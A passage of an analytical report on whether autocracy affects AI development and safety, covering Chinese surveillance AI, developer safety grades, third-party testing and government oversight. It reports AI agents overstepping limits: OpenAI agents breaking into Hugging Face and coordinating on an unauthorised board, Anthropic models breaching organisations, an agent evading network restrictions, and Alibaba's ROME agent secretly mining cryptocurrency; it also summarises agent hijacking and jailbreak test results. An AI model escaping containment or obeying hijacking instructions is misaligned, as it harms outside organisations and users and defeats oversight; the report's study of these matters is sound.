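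Countries with more electoral competition had stricter limits on lead, after controlling for income. Turnout had no effect by itself, but the effect of competition was about a quarter larger when turnout was 19 percentage points above average. This suggests that elections reduce pollution only if the government could lose them.

The evidence on lobbying is weaker. Countries with more environmental groups had stricter limits in the main estimate, but not in most of the alternative estimates that used the 1996 count of groups. Fredriksson and colleagues also found looser limits where more vehicles used leaded petrol, and interpreted this as a sign of pressure from vehicle owners. But they calculated the number of these vehicles from leaded petrol's market share, which is zero in any country that has banned it, so some of this relationship results from the calculation itself.

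The study covers a single year, so it can't show how long each country kept lead in petrol after learning of the harm. A legal limit is also weak evidence of enforcement, which depends on state capacity. There are also large exceptions to the average. China, for example, had no competitive elections but ended sales of leaded petrol in 2000, the same year as most of the European Union. By then, other countries had shown that cars ran well without lead. The countries leading frontier AI development will have no such example to follow.

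### Which AI policies would be hard to reverse?

Dependence on a single AI supplier is the closest parallel to Arthur's model. A tax agency that adopts one company's system will train its staff to use it and connect its records to it, and each step makes switching more expensive. Switching is still much easier than replacing a reactor, because rival models can often do the same work with modest changes to the surrounding software. A government can keep switching easy by requiring contractors to store data in open formats and by regularly testing a second supplier. These measures would also give rival companies a reason to oppose lock-in, much as catalytic converters gave carmakers a reason to oppose lead.

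Surveillance systems are harder to remove because the police benefit from them and can use them against critics. In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou restricted the movements of more than 1,300 people by turning their COVID health codes red. Many of them wanted to protest about frozen bank deposits. The authorities punished five officials after a public outcry, but the case shows how easily officials can repurpose such a system. Democracies also find these powers hard to give up. In 2008, the US Congress authorised warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad, under a programme that also collects some Americans' messages. The law had an expiry date, but Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

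In an autocracy, such a system may not end until a new ruler takes over, as with Lysenko, and it would never end if AI made the ruler's hold on power permanent.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so a government that regrets allowing it can do little more than forbid later releases. The harm may fade as newer models replace the published one, unless that model can already do something dangerous, such as help someone design a pathogen. Even leaded petrol was easier to stop, because drivers had to keep buying it.

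Rules that delay or limit AI development are usually easier to reverse. If a government makes developers wait three months before publishing a model and the wait proves pointless, it can drop the rule, and the developers will have lost three months. Some of these rules could still become entrenched. An inspection agency that depended on fines for its funding, as China's family planning offices did, would have a reason to keep finding violations, so it shouldn't judge whether its own rules work.

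## Does autocracy speed or slow AI development?

The risks of autocratic rule depend partly on whether autocracies can build frontier AI. Economists have traditionally expected them to be poor at innovation, because inventors have less reason to take risks if the ruler can seize their profits, and because rulers may resist technologies that threaten their power. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) looks mainly at China and concludes that authoritarian institutions still reduce innovation, other things being equal.

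Autocracies may do better at large-scale construction. Gerring, Gjerløw and Knutsen (2022), in *Regimes and industrialization*, used data on most countries over 200 years and found that industrialisation is one of the few areas where autocracies may have a significant advantage. They argue that autocrats favour heavy industry because their supporters, security concerns and policy tools differ from those of elected leaders. Frontier AI needs new ideas as well as power plants and data centres, so this finding doesn't settle whether autocracy speeds or slows its development.

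### Unrest and facial recognition in China

The most detailed evidence comes from Chinese facial recognition. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether AI helps the Chinese government control unrest, and whether government spending on control helps AI companies. It used 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. From almost three million government contracts, it also identified 28,023 between public security agencies, mainly the police, and facial-recognition companies.

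Chinese prefectures, the level of government below the province, bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Local economic trouble could affect both, so Beraja and colleagues also used the weather, which affects whether people protest on a given day but gives the police no obvious reason to buy software months later. An algorithm selected the combinations of 18 weather measures that best predicted unrest. The unrest they predicted also led to more purchases, with an effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. However, weather alone predicted unrest poorly, and the method works only when it also accounts for whether people were protesting elsewhere in the country that day.

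The police seem to have used the software rather than just displayed it. They bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, with a larger share in desk jobs.

Measuring the effect of police AI on later protest is harder, because the prefectures with the most unrest buy the most software. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how much weather that favours unrest increased it in prefectures with different amounts of police AI. In a prefecture with an average amount, a one-standard-deviation increase in such weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the amount was one standard deviation above average, the increase was about 0.69, a quarter less. Where police had bought both AI and cameras, the weather's effect was reduced by more than half.

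Unlike the weather, the purchases aren't random, so prefectures with more police AI might also have had better policing in other ways. This is less likely given that AI bought by bodies such as schools and hospitals had no clear effect on unrest, and neither did a history of unrest. The main estimate is fairly imprecise, and it is significant at the 5% level only in versions that control for population. Police with better surveillance might also be better at keeping protests out of the news. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors generally don't target reports of local unrest, and that they found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. They don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

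### What police contracts did for AI companies

The second half of *AI-tocracy* follows companies after their first public security contract in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Over two years, the contract led to about ten more software products per company, an increase of 48.6%, and about five of the ten were for commercial customers. The companies hadn't been growing unusually fast beforehand. They also added more products than companies that won other government contracts in prefectures with equally high unrest, although controlling for company size and contract value reduces the difference from about ten products to four. They were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, a large effect because very few Chinese facial-recognition companies export.

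A police contract could help a company sell to shops by giving it the huge amounts of video it needs to train its algorithms. The company can then reuse the video, or the trained algorithms, in other products. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested this by comparing companies whose first police contract came from a prefecture with many cameras per person with those whose first came from a prefecture with few. Both groups had won police contracts, so any difference between them is less likely to reflect prestige or political connections. Over three years, the companies with access to more data released 1.9 more commercial products than the others, about 20% of their output before the contract.

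Data was probably only part of the benefit. Companies in prefectures with few cameras released about 5.8 more commercial products in the three years after their contracts, compared with 7.7 for companies in prefectures with more cameras. The extra cameras therefore account for about a quarter of the larger gain. The rest could come from money, experience or the smaller amount of data that every police contract provides. Companies did seem to value the data, since they offered lower prices to win contracts that came with more of it. A VoxChina article on this research warns that the state's interest in surveillance may promote AI at the expense of privacy.

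Together, the two studies suggest a cycle in which AI strengthens the regime and the regime's spending improves AI. But the studies count products, which *AI-tocracy* describes as mostly small inventions rather than breakthroughs. It also can't show whether the boom in facial recognition drew money and engineers away from other kinds of AI.

### Why language models may be different

The data on unrest and contracts end by 2020, before large language models became important. These models learn mainly from text and code, much of it from the public internet, so police video is of little use for training them. They also need far more computing power than facial recognition does, and their main customers are businesses and ordinary users. Unlike facial recognition, they can produce statements that embarrass the Communist Party.

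State demand could still help Chinese developers of language models. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that local governments and state-owned companies rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models in early 2025, while venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half from a year earlier. But DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so a province can use them without paying the company, whereas a police contract for facial recognition brings the developer both money and data.

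### Control and growth in Beijing

The Chinese government has alternated between helping its AI companies and restraining them. In Singer and Sheehan's account, it tightens control when it believes Chinese technology is strong and loosens it when it believes the technology is weak. From 2017 to early 2020 it mostly promoted AI. China's share of global equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, when the American share was 38%.

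Chinese regulators cracked down on technology companies from 2020 to late 2022. They stopped the financial company Ant Group from listing its shares at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in New York. New rules also required recommendation algorithms to promote "positive energy", which was too vague to enforce.

The leadership thought it could do this safely because the economy had rebounded and Chinese companies dominated facial recognition, a field the police had helped to pay for. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed that, despite this success, China had fallen behind in language models.

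By then the economy was also weak, and the government changed course. In April 2023, regulators published a draft rule that would have made developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs, which is effectively impossible. Chinese academics published objections, companies including Baidu lobbied in private, and regulators issued a much softer final version in July. Chinese companies registered 238 generative AI services with the regulator in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. Experts and industry can therefore change policy in an autocracy even without a formal veto, at least when the leadership is worried about growth.

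Censorship still adds work for developers. They have to make their models respond acceptably to politically sensitive questions, and regulators audit the results. Nobody has measured how much this slows development. Chinese models trail American ones by only about half a year, so the slowdown is probably modest unless Chinese developers would otherwise be ahead. Singer and Sheehan suggest that the party may worry less about chatbots than about social media, because a chatbot's mistake reaches one user while a post can reach millions.

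An unpredictable government also lowers investors' expected returns, even in years when it leaves companies alone. Suppose a crackdown that halves a company's value has a 5% chance of happening each year and can happen only once. The chance over five years is about 23%, so the expected loss is about 11% of the company's value. That might deter investment in an ordinary business but not in one that could grow tenfold.

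DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored the government's confidence in Chinese AI while the economy remained weak. Singer and Sheehan consider this the first time since 2017 that confidence and growth have moved in opposite directions, which makes policy harder to predict. Their theory rests on only four periods, and confidence and growth moved together in the first three, so it is hard to say which of them drove policy. Because the crackdown also hit private tutoring companies, it may have had more to do with Xi Jinping's wider political campaign than with confidence in AI.

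### Talent and chips

China trains many more top AI researchers than it employs. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those it ranked in roughly the top fifth in 2022, 47% had earned their first degree in China, but only 28% worked there. In 2019, the shares were 29% and 11%. The share working in China more than doubled over a period that included most of the crackdown.

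Some researchers leave autocracies to escape political control, but many leave for better pay or stronger universities. India, a democracy, also loses many of its best researchers. Since DeepSeek's breakthrough, the Chinese government has tried to limit its losses by telling leading AI researchers to avoid travel to the United States. Some DeepSeek employees have reportedly given up their passports. These measures may keep people in the country, but they could also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from coming home.

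Since October 2022, American export controls have restricted China's access to advanced chips. Singer and Sheehan think their early effect was modest, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. Later restrictions may have done more, and a shortage of chips may have delayed DeepSeek's next model.

The US chip export controls on China stem from the rivalry between the two countries rather than from China's regime type. The United States has licensed advanced chips for the United Arab Emirates, which is also a closed autocracy. The controls also cannot explain why China was behind when ChatGPT appeared, because they had been in force for less than two months.

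### The Gulf states as hosts

Angela Zhang, a legal scholar, argued in Project Syndicate in September 2024 that authoritarian government gives China and the Emirates an advantage in AI. Surveillance creates demand for AI, and the state can direct money through public companies and sovereign wealth funds. Weak enforcement of privacy and copyright law also makes data easier to get. Emirati companies, for example, could train models on anonymised hospital records. Cheap electricity helps too. Zhang's main example was Falcon, a language model from a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi, which in 2023 matched or beat models from Meta and Google on several measures.

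Falcon did not turn the Emirates into a frontier developer. Some of the advantages Zhang described were smaller than they looked. American developers trained on large amounts of copyrighted text anyway and dealt with the lawsuits afterwards, and they have raised very large sums from private investors. The United States had extended its chip licensing rules to the Emirates in 2023, so the country did not have the unrestricted access to chips that Zhang thought it had.

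The Gulf states' largest AI projects now involve hosting systems that American companies design. In May 2025, the Emirates and the United States announced plans for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first large project is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt data centre that G42 agreed to build and OpenAI and Oracle agreed to operate. The first 200 megawatts are due in 2026.

A monarchy can assign land, power and money to a data centre without much local opposition, but it needs American permission to buy Nvidia's most advanced chips. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of these chips each. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, less than 2% of the Abu Dhabi campus's planned capacity.

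Hosting a model in an autocracy creates a risk that the ruler will seize its weights. If an American company runs its best model in Abu Dhabi, a copy of the weights is on machines in a country where no court or legislature can stop him from taking them. Encryption and the threat of losing future chips would deter him, but that threat matters less if he thinks he already has what he needs.

### Spreading a technology through the economy

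Jeffrey Ding questions the importance of building the best model first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country gains most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through the whole economy. Before the First World War, for example, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States trained more ordinary mechanical engineers and used new machinery across many industries. In separate work, Ding found that China scores much higher on innovation than on how widely its companies and people use new technology. He compared this with the Soviet Union, which had excellent scientists but struggled to get their inventions into general use.

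Chinese leaders seem to agree on the importance of using AI throughout the economy. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* contrasts this emphasis with the American fixation on artificial general intelligence. Even the Chinese term for "general" in that phrase suggests something in wide use. But Singer and Sheehan describe the government's "AI+" campaign as more of a rallying cry than a plan. Liaoning province responded with a target of a 100-billion-yuan AI industry by 2027. Provincial officials gain favour by announcing such targets, whether or not local factories end up using AI well.

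If Ding is right, state capacity matters more than the ability to fund a few excellent laboratories. Spreading AI takes competent technical colleges, common standards and local officials who can tell a useful system from a bad one. Poor schools would hold back a democracy as much as an autocracy.

But his argument is about economic power and applies only partly to catastrophe. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as one laboratory has built it, even if few companies use it. Wider use matters more for accidents in hospitals, power grids and other services. A country that adopts AI in these services faster than it can train inspectors would have more places for something to go wrong.

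### Regime, wealth and market size

Comparing China with the European Union helps separate the effect of autocracy from other influences on AI development. The EU is democratic, has an economy about as large as China's and can buy American chips, yet its best-known developer, Mistral, trails the leading Chinese ones. Autocracy has therefore not stopped China from overtaking democracies with similar resources. The comparison is imperfect because the EU has 27 national governments and less venture capital than the United States.

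India is a democracy with slightly more people than China, but it is much poorer and has no frontier developer. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which are rich autocracies with small populations, have none either. Wealth, a large market and a large supply of engineers seem to matter more than regime type, although with so few countries this is only a rough pattern. It also doesn't show whether a democratic China would have done better or worse.

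Every prefecture in the data for *AI-tocracy* has the same national regime, so the paper can't show whether autocracy speeds or slows AI development. It shows what happens when police spend more on surveillance, and an elected government that spent as much might help its AI companies just as much. Zhang is right that European law now largely bans live facial recognition in public places, which limits police demand for surveillance AI. But Britain is also a democracy, and its police use live facial recognition on the streets of London.

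## How American and Chinese AI developers handle safety

If autocracy makes AI accidents more likely, developers in autocracies should handle safety differently from those in democracies. Safety practices include publishing plans for handling dangerous capabilities, testing for those capabilities before release, letting outsiders check the results, keeping model weights private and admitting what goes wrong. American developers do better than Chinese ones on most of these, but developers within each country differ widely, and regime type explains only some of the gap between the two countries.

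### Grades for nine developers

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, an American nonprofit that also campaigns on AI risk, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Seven researchers and governance experts, one of whom runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, then graded nine companies on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Developer | Country | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing |
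|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | D |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
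| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

The five American companies scored an average of 1.78, and the three Chinese companies 0.74. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American, is about twice the gap between those averages. xAI scored below two of the three Chinese companies. Mistral came last, even though France is the most democratic of the three countries. Something other than regime type must explain the xAI and Mistral results.

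The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a developer that tests its models carefully but publishes nothing will score badly. One indicator is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral didn't. Z.ai answered it and still got an F for risk assessment, so not answering can't account for all of the Chinese companies' low marks.

### Published frameworks

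A safety framework states in advance which capabilities a developer would consider dangerous and what it would do if a model had them. All five American companies have published one, and none of the three Chinese companies has. The Future of Life Institute, which rates the companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2025), thinks the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect China's regulations rather than their own efforts. Z.ai had said it was developing a plan for existential risk, but six months later the reviewers still gave it an F in that area.

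Some Chinese organisations have safety frameworks. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, published one in 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. It defines "red lines", which are outcomes that must never happen, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings that a model could contribute to one. The lab followed it with test results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). The research is useful, but the lab doesn't decide which models DeepSeek or Alibaba releases.

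Thirteen Chinese companies have also signed voluntary commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. An agent is a model that can act by itself, for example by sending emails or running code. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in October 2025 that no Chinese company had fulfilled the safety commitments that developers from several countries made in Seoul in 2024, although companies elsewhere also had a patchy record.

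Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. At OpenAI, senior executives can overrule the internal safety group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release against the chief executive's wishes. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement. Competition would produce the same retreat under any regime, as the racing models predict. So the American companies' advantage is mostly that outsiders can read their rules and notice when they change.

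### Testing before release

American developers publish far more than Chinese developers about their tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or evading the developer's control. The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with the broadest tests and Anthropic with solid work on whether its models scheme against their users. xAI's tests have large gaps, and it published no data on whether its models can automate AI research. The institute gave all three Chinese companies an F for risk assessment.

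Outside organisations in China do some of this testing. Concordia AI runs a platform that tracks models from 15 developers worldwide for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Its first report, summarised in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, covered the third quarter of 2025. Risk scores stayed low for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models, and rose and then fell for DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models. xAI's Grok got worse on loss of control. Like the American index, the report found large differences between companies under the same government.

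More recent results are less encouraging. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while progress on safety against loss of control had stalled. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, also tests models. It invited companies to register for a new round of evaluations this year, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But registration is voluntary, so the scheme may mainly attract companies that expect to do well, and CAICT has published only brief, anonymised results. Its public safety benchmark has also narrowed. The April 2024 version covered whether models sought power or were hostile to humans, but the May 2025 update reported only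 how often models made things up, according to *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Chinese customers therefore can't learn much from these tests about the safety of a particular product.

American chip controls may be part of the reason Chinese companies test less. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, several people argued that a shortage of computing power leaves Chinese developers with fewer resources for testing. The argument is plausible, but Chinese companies have an interest in making it because they want the controls lifted.

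### What American testers found

Third-party tests don't rely on what each company chooses to disclose. The best-known result comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested how easily attackers could hijack agents. CAISI defines agent hijacking as hiding malicious instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a website, to make it do something harmful.

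According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models evaluated. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

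*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports tests in which an attacker tried to steal the codes that people use to confirm a login. Agents based on DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out the codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models. DeepSeek's models were also more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

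These DeepSeek models were clearly less secure, but a later test suggests the Chinese political system wasn't the reason. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on a Chinese model released in June, and none ever worked. GLM-5.2 also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks an automated system tailored to it, though not as long as closed American models. Z.ai works under the same government as DeepSeek, so autocracy doesn't prevent a developer from making its agents hard to hijack.

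GLM-5.2 did worse on other safeguards. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a web browser. It answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

The comparison also partly measures how companies release their models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2's published weights on its own servers, but it tested the American models' safeguards in the versions the public uses, including any filters around the model. Z.ai could add filters to its own online service, and CAISI warns that tests of that service might give different results. Comparing only open-weight models from both countries would separate nationality from the method of release. The 2025 evaluation included an American open-weight model, gpt-oss, but NIST's summary doesn't report its hijacking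 rate separately.

CAISI is also subject to political direction. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary presented the DeepSeek results as a contest between American and "adversary" AI. Politics probably affects which models CAISI tests more than what it finds, since its report on GLM-5.2 includes several findings favorable to Z.ai. But the figure of 12 is now old. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, it reported the model's capabilities and costs but no hijacking results.

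### Does the danger come from the political system?

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a CNAS report on seven leading Chinese developers, uses the hijacking result in a broader argument. Remler accepts that any capable AI system without good safeguards is risky. But he thinks the most significant risks of Chinese AI come from a party-state that tolerates no independent centres of power and treats AI as a tool of statecraft. He covers threats to American national security, including propaganda and economic dependence as well as catastrophe. He mostly leaves out uncontrolled behaviour by AI systems, because it may not be unique to Chinese ones.

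One way to test this argument is to ask whether each problem would disappear if the same company, with the same money and chips, moved to a democracy.

Chinese rules require AI systems to reflect "socialist core values". CAISI asked models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and counted how many Communist Party talking points appeared in the answers. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek's original R1 scored 9.3% and R1-0528, released four months later, scored 25.7%. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models scored between 1.4% and 3.6%. Ticong reported only 12% for DeepSeek's V3.1, which came out after R1-0528, so the figures don't support Remler's claim that alignment with the party is deepening with every new model.

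Political training might also make a model's code less safe. Remler cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned a topic the party considers sensitive. If 20% of its code normally had such flaws, the share would rise to as much as 30%. This would mean that censorship can lead directly to accidents. The finding deserves more study, but it comes from one company and covers only one model.

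A company's ability to refuse its government also depends on the regime. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to help the intelligence services, and a company can't appeal to an independent court. American developers also allow military use. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on it between 2024 and 2026, and Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped the American military choose targets in Iran. But according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. No Chinese developer could safely refuse such a demand. Even so, the ability to refuse gives a company limited control over how its model is used. Anthropic's chief executive later conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the system in one deadly strike.

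Weak safeguards, by contrast, would probably remain after the move. Remler reports that several Chinese developers' models almost stopped refusing harmful biology questions when the companies switched to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Tencent's refusal rate fell from 98% to 6% and ByteDance's from 96% to 7%. The rates recovered only after public benchmarks had exposed the fall. Remler takes this as a sign that the companies patch their models to match published scores. Commercial haste would explain this pattern equally well, and Mistral, based in democratic France, also does badly on safety benchmarks. The recovery suggests that outside testing can change what Chinese companies do, which is mildly encouraging.

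Publishing a model's weights creates the same danger in any country. Anyone who downloads the model can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing, and the developer can't cut them off. Remler acknowledges that American open-weight models share this weakness. As a contrast, he cites a case in which Anthropic, because it ran Claude itself, was able to catch a likely Chinese group using the model for an almost fully automated hacking campaign. Chinese developers have commercial reasons to publish their weights, since free models help a company that is behind win users, and the Communist Party also wants Chinese AI to spread. Some Chinese developers are becoming more cautious. Concordia AI reported this autumn that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages and that Moonshot AI's Kimi had new limits on offensive hacking.

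Remler's argument is strongest for censorship, espionage and the state's power over companies, which matter most for deliberate harm by rulers. It is weaker for accidents and misuse by criminals, where his evidence mostly concerns poor safeguards and open weights. The regime could still contribute indirectly to accidents and misuse. Chinese regulators focus on political content, according to the Asia Society, and developers generally treat safety as compliance, so a company with a small safety team will probably address politically sensitive answers before the risk of biological weapons.

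### The American incidents of 2026

The most serious AI incidents made public this year happened at American developers. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had coordinated the attack on an unauthorised message board. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April.

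In both cases, very capable models were running in test environments that did not contain them, at companies that compete to release the next model. Autocracy had nothing to do with either case. This is evidence against the claim that AI accidents are most likely in China, but it is limited because American models are more capable. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as a model that Anthropic had released in February. If Chinese developers are equally careless, they may have similar incidents once their models catch up.

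Both American companies then slowed down. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. After an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access in September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models and reportedly shelved a release planned for October. Both companies paused even though they had weakened their pledges to do so unilaterally, so a written commitment is an imperfect guide to what a developer will do. But the pauses came after the breaches, and each company decides for itself when to resume.

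On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Independent channels like this give democracies an advantage in hearing bad news, because a victim that is free to speak can reveal an accident before the developer does, or even before the developer knows about it. This works only when an accident harms someone outside the company. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI to report it.

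### Why few Chinese disclosures prove little

At least one comparable disclosure has come from China. In a technical paper, researchers linked to Alibaba reported that during training, an experimental agent called ROME had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to. Chinese researchers can therefore publish embarrassing results, at least when the damage is small and has no political significance.

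If Chinese developers disclose fewer incidents than American ones, they may have had fewer, noticed fewer or reported fewer. Weaker models would cause fewer break-ins. A company that runs few tests and keeps poor logs could have an incident without finding out, and even OpenAI took days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. A company might also tell only the authorities. Remler notes that China already requires companies to report software vulnerabilities to the government before publishing them.

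The absence of reported incidents is stronger evidence of safety when a developer is more likely to disclose them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer had a serious incident this year. Hearing nothing lowers that chance to about 17% if the developer discloses 80% of its incidents, but only to about 47% if it discloses 10%. Nobody knows the disclosure rate for Chinese developers. The same caution applies to American developers that have reported nothing, and reporting bias could easily make the most open companies look the most dangerous.

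### What American security experts think

*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports the results of a 70-question survey of national security professionals, including former US under secretaries and retired senior officers. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute and with support from the Future of Life Institute. The survey closed before this year's security incidents became known.

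Respondents most often worried that adversaries would misuse AI, for instance to create biological or cyber weapons, and 72% put this among their top three threats. A third expected humans to permanently lose control of AI within ten years. Forty percent saw at least a 5% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a catastrophe, which the survey defined as an event that kills at least 10 million people.

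Although their profession is competition with other states, 61% of the survey's respondents said that the probability of an AI catastrophe was at or above the level they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. Only 40% put that probability at 5% or more, so at least 21% must think that it is below 5% but still at or above the level they would accept.

The specialist parts of the survey had few respondents. Of the 42 who answered the cybersecurity questions, 93% wanted mandatory rules to reduce cyber risks from AI, and 57% expected attackers to gain an advantage over defenders in the near term. Even if these respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on the 57% figure would be about 15 percentage points, so the survey can't establish that most cybersecurity experts expect this. Security experts also aren't necessarily good at forecasting AI. The survey is better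 evidence of what people who advise governments believe than of how large the risk is.

### What Chinese researchers say at home

Chinese scientists also discuss the risk of losing control of AI, often with domestic audiences. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines three prominent scientists, mainly through speeches and interviews in Chinese that nobody promoted abroad, so they were probably not just trying to reassure the West. But they work under political limits, and scientists who disagree with party policy usually avoid saying so.

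Zhang Bo, who helped found the field of AI in China, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines that were still rudimentary, though they had expected this to happen only when machines approached human intelligence. He sees a basic conflict between intelligence and control, because a machine needs some freedom to act intelligently. Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, which gives him a commercial reason to stress the problem.

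Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, co-wrote a 2021 paper on managing the risks of artificial general intelligence. In 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He later said the right response to a sharp spear is to build a stronger shield, which suggests he now prefers better defences to slower development. However, his academy has produced little safety research.

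Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, argues that safety should advance at the same rate as capability. He has done more than the other two to act on his views, since his lab does much of China's best work on testing for dangerous capabilities. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, he also has an official role as chair of a working group whose vice-chairs come from several state bodies, including a research institute of the police ministry. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

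These three are among the most outspoken scientists in China, so their views don't show what a typical Chinese researcher thinks. Others with influence are less worried. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence but ranked it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

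## Governments' technical capacity to oversee AI

A government that can test models and read developers' internal records doesn't have to rely on what companies choose to publish. Overseeing frontier AI involves knowing what developers are building, testing it, protecting it from theft, stopping it if necessary, and responding when something goes wrong. The table gives rough ratings for four governments, based on the evidence that follows.

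| Task | United Kingdom | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing | Fair, through voluntary access | Fair, through state laws and voluntary access | Good | Good for public services, poor for internal models |
| Testing | Good | Fair | Poor so far | Good for political content, poor for catastrophic risks |
| Preventing theft | Fair | Fair | Poor | Unclear |
| Stopping | Poor | Poor | Good within its own market | Good |
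| Responding | Fair and improving | Poor | Untested | Fast reporting on paper |

### Knowing what developers are building

The European Union has the strongest legal right to this information. Under its AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will use more than 10^25 operations in training, a level that frontier models now exceed. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents and fine companies that withhold them.

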